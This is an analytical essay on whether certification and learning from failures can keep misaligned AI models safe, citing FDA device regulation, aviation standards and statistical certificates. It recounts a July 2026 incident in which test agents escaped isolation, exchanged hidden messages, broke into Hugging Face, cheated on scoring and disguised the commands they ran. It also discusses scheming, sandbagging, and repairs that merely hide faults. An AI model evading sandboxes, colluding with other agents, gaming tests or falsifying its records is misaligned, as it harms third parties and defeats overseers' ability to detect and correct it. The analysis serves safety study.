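Suppliers can't recall old copies of ordinary software either, since they can't delete a program from a computer that is never online, and society has tolerated this. But most owners of vulnerable servers eventually install the patch, because they are usually the first to be harmed by an attack, whereas someone who uses a model to attack other people's computers wants the model for its hacking ability and will keep the old copy on purpose.

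Hacking tools are a closer comparison. In April 2017 a group published one reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, and a month later a worm called WannaCry used it to infect more than 200,000 computers. Nobody could recall the tool, but Microsoft had already patched the flaw it relied on, and each computer that installed the patch was safe from it. A model is harder to defend against with patches because it can look for new flaws after the old ones are fixed.

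The comparison with ordinary software is closer for misalignment. Few people want an agent that ignores their instructions, so most people running an open-weight model would welcome a repaired version, if they heard about it and could tell that theirs was faulty. Some would be slow to switch, as some were with Log4j. The size of the largest models also limits the number of copies in use. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so running it requires a cluster of expensive chips. But some of these copies would belong to people who had removed the safety training, and one careless owner is enough to leave a dangerous agent running.

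Open weights do help with repair. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can test, freeze and fix it without waiting for the developer, and outsiders can study how the model fails. Chen and colleagues used open-weight models for most of their experiments.

### Removing a tendency or blocking it

New instructions and filters do not change the model's weights, so any tendency the model had is still there, only less likely to have an effect. These measures may be good enough for a chatbot that occasionally gives a harmful answer. They are less dependable for an agent such as Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked in the replays even after researchers added an instruction not to.

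Going back to an earlier version removes whatever the update added, but not a tendency the earlier version already had. OpenAI described the version of GPT-4o it restored as more balanced, but did not describe it as free of sycophancy. Withdrawing a hosted model stops it from harming users, but the next model may acquire the same tendency if the developer trains it in the same way.

The most direct way to prevent a tendency from forming is to retrain the model without the data or reward that caused it. The developer has to know the cause, and Moonshot's result suggests that even then retraining may only partly work, because a model can learn the same tendency from other material.

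Fine-tuning can remove a bad tendency or merely hide it, and ordinary tests may not show which has happened. Looking inside the model is the best hope of finding out. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to nasty characters became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model still passed every test of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained on 5 per cent insecure code did misbehave, but only when the question contained the right cue. The two groups used different mixtures of data, so their results only suggest that the feature can reveal a hidden tendency. If that holds up, developers could use such features to check whether a repair has removed a tendency, without having to guess the cue. They would still need to know which feature to watch, and Wang and colleagues found theirs by studying a fault that someone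 had already discovered.

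## Whether certification methods carry over to trained models

Certifiers of flight software ask for requirements, links from each requirement to its code, tests that exercise the code, a fixed version, and control over every later change. Suppose a carmaker wants to certify a trained model in the same way. The model uses camera images to detect pedestrians in front of the car, so that the car can brake by itself.

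| Step | Braking model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Works in altered form | Fails for most uses |
| Tracing | Works in altered form | Mostly fails |
| Coverage | Fails for neurons, works for a list of conditions | Fails |
| Fixed version | Works | Works for the weights only |
| Control of changes | Works in altered form | Works only as far as the tests reach |

The carmaker cannot write a full requirement because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why it trained a model instead of writing a program. It can still set a target, such as detecting 99.9 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres, and list the conditions in which the model must meet it, such as darkness and rain. The training images then serve as the detailed requirements. If they include no wheelchair users, detecting them is in effect not a requirement, even if the written target covers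 everyone.

An inspector cannot identify which of a model's weights detect wheelchair users, but the carmaker can show which training images include wheelchair users and which test images check that the model detects them. Tracing each requirement to data in this way reveals any that somebody forgot to cover.

Trained models have no good substitute for tracing in the other direction, from code back to requirements. Aviation engineers do this to find functions that nobody asked for, but a model's unrequested abilities are not in a separate place where an inspector could find them. This hardly matters for the braking model, whose only possible outputs are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". It matters much more for a general-purpose model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became good at exploiting software flaws although Moonshot had not meant to teach it that. Lee and colleagues describe such capabilities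 as "discovered after training rather than defined before it".

The carmaker can easily keep the version fixed by storing the file of weights and checking that every car has an identical copy. The behaviour of a frontier model also depends on its standing instructions, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use, so it can change even when the weights stay the same.

When engineers change a flight program, they work out which parts the change could affect and retest those. Retraining can alter every weight, so the carmaker has to rerun all the tests on its braking model, which may take only a night of computing. The developer of a frontier model can rerun all its tests too, but those tests cover a small part of what people will do with the model.

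### Why running every neuron shows so little

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is useless for judging tests of a neural network, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues found that a few inputs ran all the code in the networks they studied. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates.

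A programmer who reads the payroll program's overtime branch can see what test it needs and which other inputs that test covers. A neuron has no stated purpose, so if no test activates it, the engineer doesn't know what kind of test is missing. If a test does activate it, the engineer still learns little about how the model will handle other images.

For example, suppose one neuron in the braking model responds to upright shapes and another to bright backgrounds. A picture of a pedestrian at dusk activates the first, and a picture of an empty road in sunshine activates the second. These two tests cover both neurons, but neither includes a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. In that case, the bright light might cancel the effect of the upright shape, and the model would miss the pedestrian.

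Branches can also interact badly, but programmers deliberately limit this, while in a typical network most neurons feed many others. Even a network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural images. The carmaker would do better to cover the conditions on its list, including low sun.

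### How the FDA reviews AI in medical devices

Regulators already authorise trained models in medicine. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026, covering about 1,200 distinct devices. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. About three-quarters are in radiology, where a model might flag a possible tumour on a scan or remove noise from the image.

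The FDA cleared 1,553 of the AI devices, or 96.2 per cent, because the maker showed that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The Therac-25 reached the market through the same kind of judgement. The earlier device may also have qualified by resembling one before it, and Alshahrani cites research that traced many AI devices back to devices with no AI. Only 21 authorisations went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices.

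The FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, but makers of AI devices want to retrain them. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which the FDA reviews along with the device. A plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how to carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. The maker can then make those changes without asking the FDA again.

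The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the maker can retrain the model to reduce false alarms and install the new version in hospitals if it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In a second version of the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan did not include it.

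Comparing each update with the original device is a sensible rule, because if each version only had to be nearly as good as the last, several small losses could add up to a large one.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, describe an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from chest scans. The update was substantial, adding a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to detect more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80 per cent of those without it. The new version also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the original on either measure, after allowing for chance.

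Both versions read the scans of the same 300 patients. The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, and the original in 34. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the new version correctly cleared 191 and the original 188. The new version passed, although an improvement of three patients on each count could easily be luck. The team, which included staff of the maker, IMVARIA, makes no stronger claim. The scans came from a collection that ended in 2018, so the test compares the two versions fairly but doesn't show how either performs on today's scanners and patients.

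Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The EU's AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add such plans to EU medical device law. They would cover only changes that the maker can foresee, and makers of innovative AI systems often cannot foresee changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

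A rule that requires a new submission for each new ability is tolerable for software that reads scans. But each new frontier model gains abilities that its developer did not plan, so the rule would apply to nearly every release.

The FDA has much less experience with models of that kind. As of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, which writes text or makes images, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, report that some members of an FDA advisory committee compared the task to evaluating doctors, with standard tests followed by supervised use, though they acknowledged that AI systems do not reason like people. Licensing lets one person do many kinds of work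 that no examiner has checked individually, but examiners have long experience of how people who pass medical exams go on to behave, and none with a new kind of model.

### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work together with one, and Level 3 systems decide and act largely by themselves. EASA's 2024 guidance covers the first two levels and develops the idea of "learning assurance", in which developers provide evidence about the data and the training instead of the evidence DO-178C requires about how people wrote the code. This evidence is meant to show that the model will also work on inputs that were not in its training data.

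EASA has since opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed third issue of the guidance, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a proposed rule on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, but the binding rules are not as far along as the guidance.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the American and European aviation industries, are preparing a joint standard (to be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324) on developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee has concentrated on models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in flight, which are the easiest to freeze and test.

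In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends existing car safety standards to AI. It sets requirements for the data, the training, the tests and the argument that the result is safe enough. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard and must later convert or withdraw.

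All of these documents deal with narrow functions, such as recognising a runway or a pedestrian. Narrowness also makes mathematical proof possible in a few cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system met exact safety properties. Each network had about 300 neurons and only a few inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state precisely what a network must never do, which nobody can do for a general-purpose assistant.

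### A safety case for a frontier model

A safety case suits frontier models better than a fixed list of steps because it lets a developer choose the evidence. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into three parts: a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about the system; the evidence, which is what testers observed; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out part of a safety case for misalignment.

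- Claim. The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers would reject.
- Argument. To scheme successfully, a model would have to understand its own situation and get around oversight without anyone noticing. A model that fails at simple versions of these tasks cannot manage the real thing.
- Evidence. Phuong and colleagues wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. None of the frontier models they tested in 2025 reached a worrying level on either.

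The weakest part of the case is the argument that a model that fails an easy task cannot do a harder one. This holds only if the test measured the model's best performance. Testers may have failed to draw that out, or the model may have done badly on purpose. The second possibility is especially troublesome because a model that could convincingly fake failure would have some of the ability the tests are meant to detect. Discounting this possibility was reasonable in 2025, when models struggled even with simple tasks.

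This claim also won't hold indefinitely. AISI caught Mythos 5's attack in July 2026, but the model had tried to hide what it was doing, so a developer could no longer comfortably argue that such a model is unable to scheme. The developer would have to argue instead that the model is unwilling to scheme, or that monitors would stop it. Tests of willingness are less convincing if the model can recognise them, and the argument about monitors holds only if the model cannot mislead them.

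Developers often claim only that a new model is no worse than what people already use. Lee and colleagues warn that the older system may never have been certified either. A chain of such comparisons, like a chain of medical devices each judged equivalent to an earlier one, may not lead back to anything that someone showed to be safe.

One proposal is to link each claim in a safety case to current measurements, so that the case changes when the model does. Its example is an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts, a much narrower use than the release of a frontier model. Still, a safety case lets a reviewer see which assumptions to challenge, while a reviewer given only a list of test scores has to guess why the developer thought they were enough.

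### A statistical certificate

In April 2026 Levy and Perl proposed a way to certify a model without looking inside it. An authority publicly sets a maximum failure rate and the variations in input that the system must handle. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two existing statistical tools. The model passes if the upper bound on that rate is below the maximum.

For the braking model, the developer would start with an image in which the model correctly detects a pedestrian. A computer would then make many slightly altered copies, for example with random glare or scratches on the lens, and record the model's confidence in the wrong answer for each one. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the developer can calculate how often the model would give the wrong answer, even if it never did in the test.

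Suppose a model's confidence in "no pedestrian" averages 0.2, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.05, and the model makes a mistake when that confidence reaches 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, which a normal distribution reaches about once in a billion times. The developer can therefore estimate an error rate of the kind used in aviation from perhaps a few thousand images.

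But almost none of those images provide evidence about scores so far from the average. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped, but scores far from the average are more common in it. If the scores followed that distribution, with the same average and standard deviation, the chance of a mistake would be about one in 53,000. The method tests whether the scores are normally distributed, but it can check the curve only where there are scores. Levy and Perl report that language models often fail this test when someone changes single characters in a sentence, and that the formal guarantee is then lost.

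The estimates can still be accurate. In one such experiment, the method estimated that 94.44 per cent of altered sentences left the answer unchanged, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 per cent. This is impressive for a rate of about 94 per cent, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as one in a billion.

The developer then repeats the procedure on many images and averages the results. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average could be from the true one. To be 99 per cent confident that the error is no more than t, the developer needs about

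n = ln(100) / (2t²)

images. If t is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a billion images a second this would take 73 years, and the model would pass only if its measured failure rate was zero. Simply counting failures would take about 4.6 billion clean cases at the same level of confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Their braking example sets out the procedure and does not report certifying a real car.

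Even a successful certificate would leave a lot untested. The method tests only images that the model already gets right, so a model that misses one pedestrian in ten could pass if its correct answers stayed the same when the images varied. The certificate is valid only if the test images are representative, and it lapses if conditions change. It also covers only accidental variations, not deliberate attacks.

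For misalignment, the main problem is that the certificate measures how steady a model's answers are, and a model that gives the same dishonest answer however the question is worded is perfectly steady. The proposal's first stage is more useful for frontier models than its second, because a regulator who has to publish an acceptable failure rate must admit that there will be failures and say how many are too many.

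### Whether a standard can come before the science

Levy and Perl think AI standards can mature as aviation's did. They point out that aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours came from decades of expert deliberation, and they want standards bodies to begin the same process for AI. The history of aviation software standards partly supports them. The first standard appeared in 1982, and committees revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011. The demanding coverage rule for the most dangerous software arrived only in the 1992 version. If regulators had waited for a complete science of software, they would still have no standard, because nobody can fully explain why the 2011 version, DO-178C, works.

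The opposite view is that a standard written too early certifies only that the paperwork is complete. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Levy and Perl's description of current AI standards as "almost exclusively process-based" also supports this view. Such standards specify how to build or manage a system rather than what it must achieve.

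Lunde's figures show that a regulator can authorise more than a thousand products without anyone finding out whether most of them help patients. This doesn't mean the devices are bad, since a tool that removes noise from a scan may need only a test of image quality, and makers can give the FDA test results that they never publish as a study.

One way to decide between these views is to ask whether a bad product would fail the standard. A braking model that missed many pedestrians would fail a test on representative images, and Fibresolve's update would have failed if it had missed many more patients than the original. Early standards for such products can improve with use, because testers can find the products' mistakes by comparing their outputs with known right answers. A frontier model that concealed its aims, however, might pass every test that anyone can now write into a standard.

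Aviation also had more time between versions of its software standard, from 3 to 19 years, and every version dealt with code that people could read. Frontier models are replaced much faster, and a method that works on one model, such as the argument from inability, may not work on its successor.

Some requirements don't depend on a mature science of evaluating models. A standard could already require developers to record exactly which version they tested, rerun the tests after every change, and state in advance which results would stop a release. Certification would then show only that the developer had done these things, so a regulator would have to avoid calling the model itself safe.

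## When learning from failures in use stops working

Whatever tests and certificates miss, people will find out by using the model. Until the developer repairs a fault, someone has to suffer each failure it causes, and a short formula shows how much that costs. Let r be the chance of failure per use, n the number of uses a day, D the number of days until a repair is in place, and h the harm that each failure does. Then

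harm before repair = r × n × D × h

The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. A shop's chatbot quotes the wrong delivery fee once in 10,000 conversations. It has a million conversations a day, each mistake costs somebody $2, and the shop fixes the fault in five days. The harm is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 × 5 × $2 = $1,000, which is probably less than looking for the fault before release would have cost.

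Now take an agent that looks after companies' networks and also handles a million tasks a day. Once in a million tasks, it breaks into a system it should have left alone and does $5 million of damage. The developer needs 60 days to notice and repair the fault. The harm is 0.000001 × 1,000,000 × 60 × $5 million = $300 million. The agent fails one-hundredth as often as the chatbot but does 300,000 times as much harm.

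D includes the time it takes to notice the fault. Let q be the chance that someone recognises a given failure for what it is, and assume that one recognised failure is enough to start a repair. On average the first recognised failure comes after 1/(r × n × q) days. If the repair then takes another R days, the formula becomes

harm before repair = h/q + r × n × R × h

The first term doesn't depend on the failure rate. A rare fault does damage more slowly, but people also take longer to notice it, so it takes 1/q failures on average for them to notice a fault, whether it is rare or common. The network agent's 60 days could be 50 days in which people recognised one failure out of 50, followed by ten days of repair work. The expected harm is at least h, since q cannot be more than 1 and people can learn from a failure only after it happens.

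Like Hoare's account of ordinary software, the formula gives an acceptable total only under certain conditions, and it can break in three ways.

- Nobody notices the failure. Then q is close to zero, D keeps growing, and the harm accumulates.
- Nobody can undo the failure. Then h has no useful upper limit, and even a very small r does not make the total acceptable. The International AI Safety Report, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".
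- The repair does not hold. Then the developer has to start again, and if the fault comes back in a form that people recognise less easily, the next round will take longer.

### Wentworth's argument

The best-known argument for expecting these breakdowns with misaligned AI is John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reasons that if this works for AI, humanity will probably survive. He concludes that most of the danger lies in the cases where it doesn't, and that researchers should concentrate on those.

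This is good advice about where to direct research, but someone could accept every step of the argument and still think those cases very unlikely. Wentworth's reasons for expecting trial and error to fail matter more here.

One reason is that people can hide problems without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect. In this method, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce highly rated ones. This rewards outputs that look good, including bad ones that the raters fail to spot.

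Suppose a model fails 100 times a day and raters can recognise 50 of the failures. Training removes 45 of those 50 and none of the others. The developer's count falls by 90 per cent, from 50 to 5, but the real number falls only from 100 to 55. Raters can now recognise one in eleven failures instead of half, so although the model is safer, its remaining faults will take longer to find.

The flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's trial users liked, supports this step, as do the repairs that only hid misalignment. But the wider public noticed the flattery within days, so a fault that the people giving feedback miss may still be obvious to others. Wentworth's description of this training method as "uniquely terrible" is too strong, because a developer who trains a model to pass any fixed set of tests runs the same risk.

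Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here, and replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. So hidden problems lead to catastrophe only if they occur in a system that can do enormous damage.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, tests it and publishes the plans. The generator passes every test, but the person never asked whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so none of the tests covered that.

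Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while slowly poisoning the public. No short laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed this harm. But in 1924 several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning, and public health experts warned against selling it. Officials let sales resume in 1926, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Small failures came first, as people who trust trial and error would expect, but it still took almost a century to act on them everywhere.

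The remaining step in the argument is that the first serious failure may be too large to learn from. Wentworth mentions two ways this could happen, a sudden jump in abilities and a model that behaves well to deceive its developers, but treats both as familiar and doesn't argue for them. This step matters most because it concerns h, and in 2022 there was hardly any direct evidence about it.

### The intrusion of July 2026

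In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part, but OpenAI was testing them without the safeguards in the customer version. The failure therefore happened before the main model had been released.

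The agents were working on 898 security tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They exchanged messages and gained access to parts of OpenAI's research network, then to Hugging Face's systems. They had already found a way to cheat on the tasks, but many expected OpenAI's scoring program to reject their answers, so they kept looking for ways to pass. The program did not make the check they expected, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

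OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how many chances the company had to stop it.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders responsible for security incidents did not learn how serious this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the tests | On-call staff advised that the tests could continue |
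| July 5 | Another alert followed after agents overloaded an internal service | It took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and began exchanging messages again | It did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on July 16 | It asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
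| July 19–20 | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | It stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

Two of the formula's conditions were not met. Staff saw the behaviour about eight weeks before OpenAI understood it, and the first repair stopped working after about a day. However, Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited. The agents obtained some private data and credentials, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

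OpenAI then shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It also strengthened the barriers around its tests. Whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the training or testing if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. In August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

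OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch a different one. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's account, objects that OpenAI tends to treat reducing the symptoms of misalignment as reducing misalignment itself. The objection applies to the barriers and the monitoring, which make a misaligned model less dangerous without changing what it tries to do. It applies less to the new training, although nobody yet knows whether the training will hold up.

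METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated independently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found the forbidden channel, some 700 of them worked on the attack, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the tasks.

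Cotra's most important finding is that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but human investigators read the same records. If agents can falsify the evidence of what they did, developers will recognise fewer of their failures.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Khlaaf says that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident, and that talk of models' intentions excuses the company. OpenAI's timeline supports much of this, since better isolation or a decision to stop in June might have prevented it. But the agents still did something nobody had asked for, and a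 developer that relies on fixing failures after they happen also has to allow for its own mistakes.

### The case that failures will come early and small

On the opposing view, AI systems will misbehave, but early enough for people to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this view to misalignment in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable on less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once, before it could do anything worse.

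Deception does not change their view. They call it an engineering problem that developers already test for, and they point out that defenders have the advantage that they can look inside the system. They also expect security measures outside the model, such as well-protected infrastructure, to limit the damage from a misaligned system, just as these measures would limit the damage from a human attacker. They think agents trained to pursue one narrow goal in the open world will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that more research could tell us.

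Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, compares AI models to Microsoft Windows in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025), his response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Nobody fully understands Windows either, and people still find security holes in it, yet they can use and improve it. Barak expects models to improve continuously too, so that developers can study each generation's failures before the next one arrives. If alignment is getting worse, he thinks people will see increasingly large accidents well before one that could kill everyone. Humanity might still fail, but it would have had "many shots and missed them all".

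Barak (2025) does not expect AI to become safe on its own. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he notes that aviation took 50 years to reduce deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold, and that AI developers do not have 50 years. He expects no single brilliant solution, just as there is none in computer security, and wants several layers of defence. Some of the work has to be done before flaws are found, because finding a flaw in a program helps much less if there is no system for delivering patches.

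He also puts detection ahead of prevention, because an attacker has to get past a lock only once but must avoid the alarm at every step. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, a 50-step attack would set it off 92 per cent of the time.

Barak thinks that even a superintelligent system that escaped control would not necessarily be fatal, because the damage it could do would depend on its power relative to everyone else's. Well-behaved systems could contain misaligned ones if they had far more computing power, and h in the formula would then stay bounded.

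Developers make a related case for releasing models gradually. Each release shows them how people use a model and what goes wrong, and gives the public time to adapt. OpenAI did this as early as 2019, publishing its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how makers of self-driving cars used the same method for two decades. Better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, and this driving produced data for further improvements.

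Gradual release limits use while the developer learns, which greatly reduces the harm from common faults but helps much less with rare ones. If the first users make 10,000 requests a day, a fault that occurs once in a million requests will appear about once every 100 days, and a two-week trial will have only a 13 per cent chance of revealing it. Limiting use also does not reduce the harm of the first failure. If one failure could be catastrophic, the developer would need to withhold dangerous powers from the model as well as limit the number of users.

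### Whether gradual progress gives more than one chance

A critic replied to Barak that continuous progress still leads from failures people can learn from to failures that kill the people who would have learned, so developers have to find a solution that works for the second kind by studying only the first. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, faults Yudkowsky and Soares for neglecting gradual progress, and *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review, concerns the same question.

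Another critic described how early failures might never appear. Models above some level of ability might reliably hide their aims and wait, while only much more capable models could seize power. Developers could then study only the models that couldn't reliably hide their aims, which might differ from the dangerous models for that very reason.

Barak answered that a model would have to succeed every time at hiding its aims while still failing at other tasks. Many copies of many models are in use, and he expects some to reveal their aims. His reply is strong if the copies act independently and the misaligned ones are bad at concealment, but weaker if copies of the same model all decide to wait.

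### What has happened since 2025

Most of the evidence so far supports the prediction that misalignment will become visible early. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a May 2026 METR report described 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. The Hugging Face intrusion and AISI's test incident came soon afterwards. These cases showed that agents break rules to complete tasks before any catastrophe had occurred. Some of the agents in July recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

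This evidence mainly concerns one kind of misalignment, in which an AI pursues success at its task in unintended ways. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) calls the intrusion a textbook example. An agent trying to pass an immediate test has no reason to delay its misconduct, so the misconduct is easy to see. A model with longer-term aims would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, and none of these incidents shows whether such a model would reveal its aims before then.

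The July intrusion counts against several of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific expectations. The research model took access to important systems that nobody had granted it, during the kind of early test that was supposed to screen out bad behaviour. OpenAI did not shut it down immediately, even after staff traced the activity to the tests. The agents were also both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company in a failed attempt to improve their scores.

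The failures are also growing quickly. Cotra writes that a typical cheat six months before the July incident involved one agent editing a test. The July incident involved more than a thousand agents. She thinks it was more than halfway from that earlier kind of cheat to a full AI takeover, and that the next warning may be less clear. This is one investigator's judgement, and nobody can reliably measure such distances. But if failures can grow this much in six months, developers cannot count on many intermediate steps.

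The incident also counts against Barak's alarm. Detection worked, with warnings in May, June and early July, but the people who received them did not stop the tests. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, had looked for this kind of weakness in frontier developers' published safety arrangements. They found someone with the stated authority to widen a model's use inside the company but nobody with matching authority to narrow it. They also warn that a sound safeguard can fail if people act on it too late.

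Well-behaved systems may fail to contain misaligned ones. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol shared a message board with agents running on the research model and joined in the intrusion.

Computer security has meanwhile become a less comforting comparison. Schneier (2026) writes that the time available to install a patch has shrunk to "immediately", because AI can work out from a patch how to attack systems that don't have it yet. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) draws a different lesson from the field's history than Barak does, arguing that current defences for language models are insufficient and that developers should design models to be secure from the start instead of adding protection later. That would be better, but nobody yet knows how to do it for a frontier model. Until someone does, Barak's layers of defence are the more practical plan, though they depend on people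 responding quickly.

### Which differences break a condition

The table ranks the main differences between models and ordinary software, most serious first, by how much harder each makes it to notice, undo or repair a misaligned model's failures.

| Difference | Noticing a failure | Undoing it | Making a repair hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses its own means to an end | It may conceal what it did | It may reach systems that nobody planned for | It may find a way around a block |
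| A repair may only hide the fault | The remaining failures are harder to recognise | Little effect | The fault returns when the right cue appears |
| The model may recognise tests | Tests may miss the fault | Little effect | Tests of the repair may miss it too |
| Outsiders may hold copies of the weights | The developer cannot see how they use them | Nobody can recall the copies | Nobody can make them install a new version |
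| Wrong answers look right | People recognise fewer of them | Little effect | Little effect |
| Nobody can trace a failure to particular weights | Little effect | Little effect | Repair is harder, but an earlier version may still work |
| Nobody understands the whole system | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect by itself |

The choice of means ranks first because it can break all three conditions and is the only difference that can turn a small fault into a very large failure. Copies of the weights also affect all three, but rank lower because ordinary programs have the same problem and most people who run a misaligned agent would want a better version. Tracing failures to their cause ranks near the bottom, though it seems the most striking difference when an engineer first looks inside a model. Developers can repair a fault before they fully understand its cause, as OpenAI did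 with GPT-4o's flattery.

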